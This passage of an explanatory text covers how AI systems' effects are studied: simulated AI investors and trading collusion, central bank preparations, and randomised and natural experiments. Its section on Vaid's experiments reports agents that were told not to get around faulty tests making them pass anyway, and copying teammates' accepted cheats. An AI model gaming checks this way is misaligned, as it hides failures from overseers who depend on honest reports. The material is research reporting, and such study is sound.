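where s is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 other active investors do. Below a strength of 0.5, it is always better to redeem. Above about 0.77, it is always better to stay. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. The first kind used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each of these investors kept a running estimate of what each action pays, usually chose the action with the higher estimate, and sometimes chose at random. They learned over 500,000 rounds. The second kind were separate copies of a language model, DeepSeek's R1, each of which received a description of the game and made one decision.

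Both kinds of investor redeemed when the fund was very weak and stayed when it was strong. At middling strengths, the Q-learning investors all redeemed below about 0.56 and all stayed above it, while some language models redeemed and others stayed.

The researchers then added a risk of default. The strength s became the probability that the investments would pay 2 rather than nothing, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language models made nearly the same decisions as before, but the Q-learning investors now redeemed even at strengths where staying paid more on average regardless of what the others did.

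#### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues explain this with the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. After each round, a Q-learning investor updates its estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

At a strength of 0.8, if everyone stays, staying pays 2 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.6. If an investor has correctly learned this average, five defaults in a row would lower its estimate to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The investor then starts to redeem and no longer sees the good outcomes that would correct its estimate.

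At this strength, the chance that any five attempts all end in default is about 1 in 3,000, but each investor faces each level of strength about 20,000 times. Early in training, the investor often stays by random choice, which can correct its estimate. But by the end, it chooses at random less than 1 percent of the time.

Each investor who redeems also makes staying worse for the rest. Once all the other active investors redeem, staying at a strength of 0.8 pays only about 1.05 on average, so a single default can push the estimated payoff below 1.

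The run therefore depends on how the researchers built the investors. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average payoff held constant, the investors stopped redeeming at strengths where staying was always better. Slower learning only delayed the run. Anand and colleagues accept that constant random exploration would make the estimates more accurate, but they consider it unrealistic because experimenting costs money. A firm that knew about the problem might still decide the experiments were worth the money, or it could give its agents a longer memory.

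#### Why identical language models disagreed

The language models had the same prompt, and the researchers had set the randomness of their answers to zero. Yet at a strength of 0.55, some models expected the others to stay, some expected them to redeem and some gave both equal odds. Tiny numerical differences between runs produced different reasoning, because nothing in the game favors one expectation over another.

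The models agreed much more once each received a private signal, its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength. All of them assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff, as economic theory predicts. The signals made the total number of withdrawals more predictable, but the models did not all act alike. In the working paper, at a strength of 0.55, 14 models stayed and 16 redeemed because they reasoned alike from different estimates. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by Anand and colleagues for the ECB, describes the result slightly differently, saying that private signals lead the models to take the same action.

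### Profits without an agreement

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated firms that used Q-learning to set prices. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them. Economists have since looked for the same pattern in real prices, including at petrol stations.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) applied the idea to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulation, a few speculators know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Large orders push the price towards the true value and reduce the speculators' advantage, so as a group they earn more by trading cautiously. But each could earn even more by placing larger orders while the others traded cautiously. The table shows the profits in a simple version of such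 a market with two traders, scaled so that each earns 100 when they compete.

| What the traders do | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 100 | 100 |
| Both hold back | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| The first trades harder while the second holds back | 127 | 84 |

Dou and colleagues found that the speculators learned to hold back in two ways. When there was little random trading to obscure what was happening, and many investors ignored information about the asset's value, the speculators learned a *price-trigger strategy*. They held back as long as the price stayed near the level that cautious trading would produce. If the price moved too far from that level, they all traded aggressively for a time, which cut everyone's profits and discouraged cheating.

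In noisier markets, the trading programs placed less aggressive orders because of a learning bias. Aggressive orders have more variable payoffs, so they are more likely to produce a loss bad enough for a program to stop placing them. The program then never learns that they would have paid well on average.

This flaw is nearly the same as the hot stove effect, but it has the opposite result for the traders. The fund investors all end up poorer because they give up an action that would have helped everyone, while the speculators all end up richer because the action they give up would have hurt their rivals. The speculators' gains come at the expense of other investors, who face higher trading costs and less informative prices.

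#### Whether to call it collusion

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to describing this behaviour as collusion. He points out that collusion means a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, whereas Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent.

Brown is right about the everyday meaning of "collusion". Economists often use the word more broadly, for any arrangement in which the threat of punishment keeps rivals from competing. The price-trigger strategy fits that definition, but the learning bias doesn't because it involves no threat. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) makes a similar distinction for programs that buy or sell large blocks of shares. Unusually high profits alone are weak evidence of collusion, and the case is stronger if the programs have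 learned to punish.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests directly for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one trader in the copy to deviate for a single round, and comparing how its rival behaves in the two versions. In Calvano's pricing game, the rival answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the firm that had undercut lost money. In a trading game, Q-learning traders held back 86 percent as much as a cartel would, but the rival did not react at all to a deviation, which was profitable. Traders programmed to optimise only for the current round held back even more, although future punishment could not have affected their choices.

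These results support Brown's objection for noisy markets. They are less informative about the price-trigger strategy, because Tran and Yu describe a market without the inattentive investors that strategy depends on. In a version with little noise, they found some retaliation, but deviating was still profitable.

The right remedy depends on what causes the high profits. If only a learning bias keeps traders from competing, one firm with better software could profit by competing, and the high profits might not last. Dou and colleagues doubt that any firm would upgrade, since its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would fall. But firms in ordinary cartels often cheat despite the same risk, because the cheater alone gets the early gains.

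### Why the studies disagree about herding

The language models in Hansen and Lee's experiment ignored other traders' choices, while the Q-learning investors in the fund game withdrew together. The two results are compatible because the fund investors never saw one another's choices before making their own. They reacted to their own losses, which the other investors' withdrawals made worse, so their behavior was a run but not herding under the strict definition.

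The agents also handle risk differently. A Q-learning agent learns only from the payoffs it has received, so a few bad outcomes can permanently change its behaviour. A language model can work out the average payoff from a written description, so bad luck doesn't have this effect. But it has to predict what the other agents will do, and the wording of the prompt can influence that prediction. When Anand and colleagues removed the financial language from their prompt but kept the payoffs the same, fewer models redeemed.

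Private information had different effects because the signals were more alike in the fund game than in the herding experiment. In the fund game, every estimate was within 0.05 of the truth, so investors could predict one another's choices. In the herding experiment, 30 percent of signals pointed the wrong way, so traders who relied on them often took opposite sides.

Small changes in training can matter as much as the type of agent. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices. Those trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but not to retaliate. Those trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts, but not to start the price war that would have deterred it. When each kind later played against a copy of itself, both earned about 96 percent of the extra profit that a cartel would, so a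 regulator who looked only at profits could not have told them apart. Only the second kind responded when its copy cut prices, and in four of nine runs the response was strong enough to make a 10 percent cut unprofitable.

A finding about one kind of agent therefore isn't enough to tell whether AI traders in general herd. Real markets will also mix different kinds of agents with people, and Anand and colleagues leave such mixtures to future research.

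### How central banks are preparing

Few firms have handed trading over to AI agents. The Brussels Times reports that 5 percent of asset managers in a 2026 survey cited by Lagarde said they had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

Worry about AI is much more common. Of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November 2026 Financial Stability Report, 87 percent named AI as a salient risk, according to the broadcaster CNA. They pointed to cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and a possible slowdown in AI earnings, so the figure is not an estimate of how likely AI traders are to herd. A few days later, Fed governor Michael Barr also named herding and collusion as risks.

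According to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*, the ECB's review that month found that euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries. Those banks could lose money if AI companies did badly, even if no AI agent ever made a trade.

The Bank of England already runs a stress exercise designed to capture feedback between firms, called the *system-wide exploratory scenario*. It runs over several rounds so that participants can respond as they learn what the others would do, whereas an ordinary stress test checks whether each bank could survive a given shock. In the example of the ten funds, a single round would show only the first fund selling, and later rounds would show the rest of the fall. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, argues that AI makes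 such work more important and should also change how central banks do it.

*Project Logos* (2026) is a joint project of the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and two centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. It puts asset managers based on language models into a simulated market and compares their portfolios with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The project aims to find out what makes the managers' decisions more or less alike, what happens under stress, and whether interventions help. BIS plans to deliver the simulation, a framework for experiments, and observations on how the agents behave. The work was still under way in June 2026.

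Breeden also suggests that central banks could use a *digital twin* of the financial system, a simulated copy that draws on current data, to explore how things might go wrong. This would go well beyond Logos, because a useful copy would have to represent the real firms and how they respond to one another. It would face the problem the benefits agency had with its backlog model, where two versions fitted the first weeks of data almost equally well and then gave very different forecasts.

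#### Changing the agents or stopping the market

Breeden also suggests including public-policy goals in the agents' objectives. A trading agent could lose points for selling into a falling market, for example. Hansen and Lee's experiment shows that instructions can change how models trade, but the more profitable instructions produced more herding. If only one fund adopted the public goal, it might lose money to its rivals, so regulators would probably have to impose the goal on all funds. They would also have to decide how much profit to give up for stability, which is again the problem of choosing weights.

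Trading halts don't require changes to the agents. A *circuit breaker* stops trading after a large price move, and Breeden raises the possibility that similar guardrails could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Anand and colleagues favour halts because they work whatever kind of AI the traders use. Circuit breakers long predate AI agents, and the flash crash of 2010 showed how quickly automated selling can build up.

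In the example of the ten funds, a halt at 95 would help if buyers arrived during the pause or managers reconsidered their rules. Otherwise, the remaining funds would sell as before when trading resumed. A halt would help even less with the Q-learning investors, because their estimates would be just as pessimistic when the fund reopened. The time a halt provides is therefore useful only if somebody can use it to find out what the agents are doing.

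### Testing a simulated market against a real one

*Agentic Trading* (2026) treats agent-based simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and notes that there are no studies of how large numbers of AI agents affect a market. Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. A regulator would need evidence that such simulations match real-world data before relying on them for forecasts.

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) compares language models with human traders by placing the models in laboratory markets where, as in earlier experiments with people, each participant's decision affects the market the others face. According to Hansen and Lee, the models were not strictly rational and varied less than people do. A simulation that used them in place of human investors could therefore understate how much real investors disagree.

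Simulated markets can also be compared with historical events. Collodel (2025), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, created 30 simulated traders with different attitudes to risk and had them forecast interest rates after each of 283 ECB press conferences held between 1998 and 2025. The spread of their forecasts is used as a measure of market uncertainty, which can be compared with what markets did. However, a language model's training data may include accounts of the aftermath, which would weaken any such test. Press conferences held after the model's training ended would be a fairer test.

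Both comparisons test whether language models behave like people, but a simulation of AI trading has to predict how AI agents behave, including how they respond to one another. The best evidence would therefore come from the agents that firms use. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on which types of AI firms use and how they were trained. With that data, a regulator could run the same agents in a simulated market, record a forecast of how similar their orders would be after a shock, and compare it with real orders when one came. The sudden loss of a widely used model would be an especially good test. If the model had been making firms trade alike, the orders of firms that used it should become less similar after it disappears, compared with those of firms that never used it.

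Tran and Yu's method could be used on those agents too, and its checks would catch many false alarms. One check runs a trader alone, since a lone trader that still seems to be colluding must be following a habit. Another multiplies all prices by ten, which should not affect a sound strategy but changed the behaviour of several language models. They also test agents instructed to punish, to make sure the method detects punishment when it exists.

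What agents write about their own reasons can be an unreliable guide to their behaviour. Most of the language models that wrote about starting price wars never started one. Anand and colleagues use such texts to explain why their investors disagreed, and the explanation is plausible because the stated beliefs match the choices. A stronger test would change an investor's beliefs about the others, for example by telling it that most will stay, and check whether its decision changes.

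## Randomised trials of systems in use

A randomised trial measures how people or AI agents respond to a system, which a simulation has to assume. If researchers assign the system at random, the groups with and without it start out alike on average, including in ways nobody has measured. A later difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the system.

The comparison is reliable only if one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome, a condition statisticians call the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. Many of the effects that make deployed systems hard to predict violate this assumption.

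### When treatment leaks between the groups

Suppose 200 people compete for 100 jobs, so half of them find work. An agency gives software advice to 100 people chosen at random. Of these, 60 find a job, compared with 40 of the others, so the measured gain is 20 percentage points. But there are only 100 jobs, so advising everyone would not raise employment. The advice had a *spillover*, an effect on people who did not receive it, and the measured gain included their loss. Spillovers can also hide a benefit. If a bank's fraud software deters criminals from targeting any of its accounts, the accounts without the software become safer too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

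One remedy is a cluster-randomised trial, which in this case would assign whole towns to get the advice or not. If people compete for jobs only within their own town, comparing towns where everyone gets advice with towns where nobody does would correctly show no gain in jobs. The trial needs many towns, because people in the same town share a local economy, and adding more people from each town does little to average out its ups and downs.

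A *two-stage* design also varies the share of people treated. Chance first decides what share of each town gets advice, then decides who gets it. Researchers can then fit an equation such as

outcome = baseline + αD + βT + γ(D × T)

where D is 1 for a person who gets advice and 0 for one who doesn't, and T is the share of local job seekers who get it. The direct effect of advice when almost nobody else has it is α. The effect of other people's advice is β for someone without advice and β + γ for someone with it. An ordinary trial treats the same share everywhere, so it can't separate these numbers.

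Some systems can't be split by place either. Cars in a city share the same roads, so rerouting half of them also affects traffic for the rest. A navigation company could instead switch a new routing method on and off for the whole city on randomly chosen days, so that all drivers are in the same group on any given day. This works if the effects fade overnight, but they often last longer. In the Los Angeles policing trial, for example, the methods were switched by the day, but both kept adding to the same crime records. Longer periods with gaps between them reduce the problem but leave fewer periods to compare.

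### Job advice that stopped working at scale

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-stage randomised trial of all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark on 17 March 2019. Recipients have to log in to the public job platform at least once a week, and the researchers changed what they saw there. One group saw the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they had listed, another saw suggestions for other occupations, a third saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the site.

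The suggestions came from a simple algorithm that counted which occupations unemployed people had moved into between 2013 and 2016 and offered the most common moves from each starting occupation. Nobody retrained it during the trial, so any feedback came from competition between job seekers rather than from new data.

The share of job seekers who received advice was zero in ten municipalities, 60 percent in 44 others and 90 percent in the remaining 44. Because people also look for work in the next town, Altmann and colleagues measured the share advised across each municipality and its neighbours.

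In a simple comparison with the control group, people who saw vacancy numbers had worked 2.2 percent more hours after a year, and the other two kinds of advice had no significant effect. The effects look different when the results are separated by how many people nearby were advised. The table shows the difference in hours worked over the year between advised and unadvised people in the same kind of area. People worked 779 hours on average.

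| Share of local job seekers advised | Suggested occupations | Vacancy numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +76 | +73 | +52 |
| 50 to 75% | +3 | +20 | +4 |
| Above 75% | −13 | −6 | −10 |

In areas where few people had advice, either kind alone raised working hours by nearly a tenth and earnings by about 8.5 percent, but this advantage disappeared where most people had it. A government deciding on a national launch would instead want to compare advised people in the areas with the most advice to unadvised people in the areas with the least. By the same estimates, that difference is only 3 to 9 hours a year.

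Job applications suggest why. People with similar profiles received similar advice. Where few job seekers were advised, those who were applied for jobs with fewer rivals, but as the share rose, they increasingly competed with one another. Unadvised job seekers did not lose out and may have gained slightly, presumably because the advised had applied elsewhere. This is the opposite of the example with 100 jobs, where every job the advised gained was one the unadvised lost. Only a trial that varied the share of people advised could have distinguished the two cases.

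The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Every advised person lived in a municipality where at least 60 percent were advised, so the local share could fall below half only near one of the ten municipalities without advice. The largest gains therefore come from a limited part of the country. To check whether these places were already better for job seekers, Altmann and colleagues looked at people unemployed a year earlier and found no link between their outcomes and the share later advised. Still, the suggestions raised the share of applications going to suggested occupations by only 2.4 percent across the whole trial, which seems too small a change to produce so much extra work.

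The agency could respond by advising fewer people. Suggested occupations helped most when a person's own occupations had few vacancies, with about four times the effect on hours in areas where advice was scarce. The agency could also count how many people it had already sent towards each occupation, which the algorithm did not do.

### Estimating the long run early

The Danish researchers could follow people for a year because the state records everyone's earnings. Companies usually make decisions after much shorter experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platform experiments typically last between three days and three months, although the companies care about results over quarters or years.

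The participants thought that effects rarely change direction after an experiment ends. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of 200 tests. But two months is short, and the known reversals involve changes that matter for side effects. Facebook removed some quality rules, including rules against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after one month but less active after two years. YouTube made the opposite change, demoting trashy videos. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

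The *surrogate index* is a way to estimate a long-run effect without waiting for it. Suppose a bank tests a lending system for six months and wants to know its effect on default over five years. Its older records cover the full five years for earlier borrowers. The bank first uses them to predict five-year default from what happened in the first six months, such as missed payments and the amount owed. It then makes this prediction for every borrower in the trial and compares the two groups:

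long-run effect = average of h(S) with the system − average of h(S) without it

S stands for a borrower's short-run outcomes, and h(S) is the average long-run outcome of earlier borrowers with the same S. If each early missed payment is associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of default, and the new system prevents an average of 0.4 early missed payments per borrower, the estimated effect is a 2-percentage-point drop in the default rate.

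*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out two assumptions this method needs, besides a sound trial. The key one is *surrogacy*, which means that among people with the same short-run outcomes and background, knowing who had the system doesn't help predict the long-run outcome. A lending system that prevented early missed payments by letting borrowers postpone payments would violate this assumption, because they would owe more later than their clean record suggests. The other, *comparability*, is that short-run outcomes predict long-run ones the same way in the trial as in the older records.

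Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, whose trial began in the late 1980s. Over nine years, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points. They hid the long-run results and built an index from data on 13,725 people in three other places. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points with the first six quarters of data, but 1.1 with only one quarter. Assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last gave 11.7, which was too high because the programme's benefits faded.

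The index came very close, but its accuracy depended heavily on the assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. The comparability assumption also failed a statistical test. People in Riverside ended up with employment about 1 point lower than people elsewhere with the same early record, though this doesn't bias the estimated effect as long as the gap is the same with and without the programme.

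Both assumptions are less likely to hold for deployed AI systems. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) considers hidden causes that affect both short-term and long-term outcomes. For instance, people with a lot of free time use an app more this week and are more likely to still use it next year. Estimates from old records then overstate how much increasing this week's use would raise use next year. In the worst case, called the *surrogate paradox*, the system raises engagement now but lowers the number of people who stay.

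Unlike a job-training course, a recommender also keeps running. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) accounts for this by predicting each period's outcomes in turn from those of the period before. This requires that earlier exposure affect later periods only through the outcomes measured in between.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) restates surrogacy as the requirement that a short-term measure have the same relationship to the long-term outcome in the treated and untreated groups, and comparability as the requirement that this relationship be the same in the old and new data. A feedback loop can change that relationship, which is the Lucas critique again. If a news app learns to win clicks with outrage, a click no longer predicts next year's loyalty as it did in the old records.

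The workshop participants generally preferred to learn such relationships from past experiments rather than from ordinary records, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to do so. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. The long-run outcomes are also mostly business ones, such as how many people still use the service, so even a surrogate index that predicted them perfectly would leave out harm to users who stay.

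### A screening trial judged on several outcomes

The Swedish mammography trial measured what happened to patients as well as how accurately the system read scans. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

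| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which appear after a clear scan and before the next one. They tend to be more aggressive, and a system that saved work by missing tumours would produce more of them. There were 82 with AI and 93 without it, or 12 percent fewer, but chance could easily explain the difference. The plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20 percent worse, and the top of that range is just within the limit. The trial is therefore good evidence that using AI was safe by this measure, but weak evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

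The higher detection rate is statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation, for a similar reason to the radiotherapy model's AUC. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The difference is 76, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within the two years. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. The detection rate includes both kinds, although the patient benefits only from finding the first.

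An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut the number of scan readings by 44 percent. This follows largely from the design, since readings would fall by 45 percent if nine scans in ten needed one reader instead of two. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this analysis covered only the first 80,033 women. At that stage the rise in detection was not quite statistically significant, and 1.5 percent of women in each group had a false alarm.

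Measuring several outcomes made it harder to overlook a loss on one because of a gain on another. A hospital would have learned nothing about missed cancers if it had looked only at workload, and might have seen little reason to change if it had looked only at interval cancers.

Two years is too short for the trial to show whether fewer women die of breast cancer. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, and they have yet to study later screening rounds or cost-effectiveness. They used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The results also do not show whether radiologists who rely on the software get worse at reading scans without it, as may have happened to doctors performing colonoscopies. If the same radiologists read scans for both groups, a loss of skill would lower both detection rates, so comparing them could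 fail to reveal it.

Some of these questions will soon be harder to answer, because fewer women will be screened without AI for comparison. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method.

### How far a ranking moves clicks

The institutions that ran the systems cooperated in the Danish and Swedish trials. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much performative power Google and Bing have over their users, without the companies' cooperation. The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results on the user's own screen before the page appeared, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. 85 volunteers used it for five months and produced about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

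Google's top result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension swapped it with the second result. When moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. On searches that normally show a shopping box, the top result received about two-thirds fewer clicks when it was second on a page with advertisements and shopping boxes than when it was first on a page without them.

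The measurements are relevant to a European competition case, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for demoting rival shopping services and displaying its own prominently. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a hypothetical rival that gets 80 percent of its referrals from Google, 70 percent of those while it ranks first or second. They estimate that Google could redirect about 30 percent of the rival's traffic with small changes to the results page.

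On average, whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. If a search engine learned only from clicks, almost any order it chose would produce clicks that favoured that order, so these orders are close to performatively stable. Quality still mattered, because the result Google ranked first drew more clicks in the top position than other results did when placed there.

The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so they may not be typical, although the Commission's own data showed a similar effect for a drop of two places. The experiment also assumes that rearranging one search does not change how people behave in the next. That is reasonable for small swaps that nobody noticed, but a lasting change could work differently. When Bing deliberately made its results less relevant in an earlier experiment described by Sigerson and colleagues, people at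 first reworded their searches and then gradually came back less often. Demoted shops would respond too, perhaps by buying advertisements. The extension accurately measures the first step of such a feedback loop, but not these later responses.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

AI agents are easy to copy and start each run with no memory of the last, so researchers can use them for experiments that would be hard to run with people, such as creating a thousand companies and giving half of them a dishonest employee. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with about 20,000 agents. (This is not the Vaid who led the hospital simulations.) Vaid *preregistered* the experiments, fixing the design, predictions and analysis in advance.

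Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one.

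Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling team members that the system accepted work if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This is a reinforcing loop, because every accepted cheat goes into the record for the next agents to read.

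Rejecting the cheat weakened the feedback loop but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw them cheated as well. Vaid mainly argues that agents treat acceptance as permission, which fits the much higher rate of cheating among agents that saw accepted cheats. But agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, which may be enough to lead some of them to cheat. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

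Warnings from honest agents acted as a balancing loop if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that nobody had labelled, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. None of the work was labelled. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was 12 percent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because Vaid randomised where the planted cheat went but not which agents later had cheating neighbours.

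It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The gap nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The results also depend on the model. Most experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models and two small open models were also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the models may rank differently on other tasks. Every problem had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often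 cheating starts in real organisations. The results do show that a company could test each agent alone, find that it rarely cheats, and still end up with a team in which nearly all of them cheat.

### Markets, rare failures and decades

Researchers can copy an organisation when its members are software and the outside world doesn't react, but not a financial market. Denmark could vary its advice across 98 municipalities, but a country usually has only one market for its government bonds. If a regulator gave AI traders to half the funds, both halves would still trade at the same prices. A crash that the AI traders caused would hit both, so the trial might show no difference between them. Switching the traders off on random days wouldn't solve this, because a crash on one day can result from what traders bought the day before.

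Even very large trials can miss rare failures. Suppose an AI screening system made a fatal error in 1 of every 100,000 women. A trial with about 53,000 women in the AI group, as in Sweden, would have a 59 percent chance of seeing no such error. It would need about 300,000 women in that group to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and a single death would not show that the software caused it. If a country used the system to screen 2 million women a year, about 20 of them would die from such errors.

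Running a trial for long enough is harder than recruiting enough participants. The Riverside trial took nine years, and few AI systems stay in use that long without major changes. By the end of such a trial, the owner would already have replaced the software being tested. A surrogate index could shorten the wait, but it needs older records of people who lived with something similar, and nobody yet has twenty years of records on children who grew up with chatbots.

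## Observing deployed systems without a trial

When nobody has run a trial, researchers can look for ordinary decisions that happened to divide similar people or places into groups, much as a lottery would. Economists call these *natural experiments*. Researchers use records of systems in real use, sometimes over many years, so they can study markets and slow effects that are hard to study in trials. But they have to argue that the groups were alike, because the groups weren't randomly assigned.

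Suppose a hospital starts using software to choose patients for follow-up care, and its readmission rate falls from 20 to 17 percent. In a *before-and-after comparison*, all 3 points count as the software's effect, although a mild winter could have caused some of the fall. Hospitals may also buy such software after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually closer to normal even without it.

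Comparing the hospital with a nearby one that doesn't use the software helps to rule out the winter as the cause. If the nearby hospital's rate fell by 1 point over the same period, the estimated effect drops from 3 points to 2. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both hospitals' rates would have changed by the same amount without the software. That assumption is wrong if the hospital with the software also hired more nurses.

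With *staggered adoption*, many hospitals start using the software on different dates, so a single outside event is less likely to explain all the changes. But comparing a hospital with one that started earlier can hide the software's effect. Suppose the software cuts a hospital's readmission rate by 2 percentage points in the first year and 2 more in the second. Hospital A starts in 2024 and hospital B in 2025. Both rates fall by 2 points in 2025, so a researcher who compares B with A will conclude that the software did nothing for B. Comparing B with hospitals that haven't started yet avoids this error.

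Cut-offs often give a more convincing comparison. If patients with a predicted risk above 30 percent get follow-up care, those at 29.9 and 30.1 percent are nearly identical except for the care, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off is probably due to the care. This comparison is called a *regression discontinuity design*. It can mislead if nurses move some patients over the cut-off, or if patients above it also get another benefit. It also uses only patients near the cut-off, so it needs a lot of records and can't show what the care does for the sickest patients.

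### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Simulated pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without an agreement. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations to find out whether anything similar happens in a real market. The stations' prices are public, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a shorter article with the same title.

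No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred it from four signs:

- how often a station changed its price in a day
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes
- how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each sign, they found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two signs fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

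Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, a factor that makes adoption more likely but affects profits only through adoption. They chose the brand's decision to adopt, because its head office might then help its stations pay for the software. They couldn't observe that decision either, so they estimated it from the share of the brand's stations that had adopted.

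Adopting the software raised a station's margin by about 15 percent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where no station had. If the software had merely helped stations predict demand, those without rivals nearby should have earned more too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition.

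In an earlier draft from 2020, Assad and her coauthors put the average increase at 9 percent, and at 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) still quote the 28 percent figure in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*.

#### What else could explain the margins

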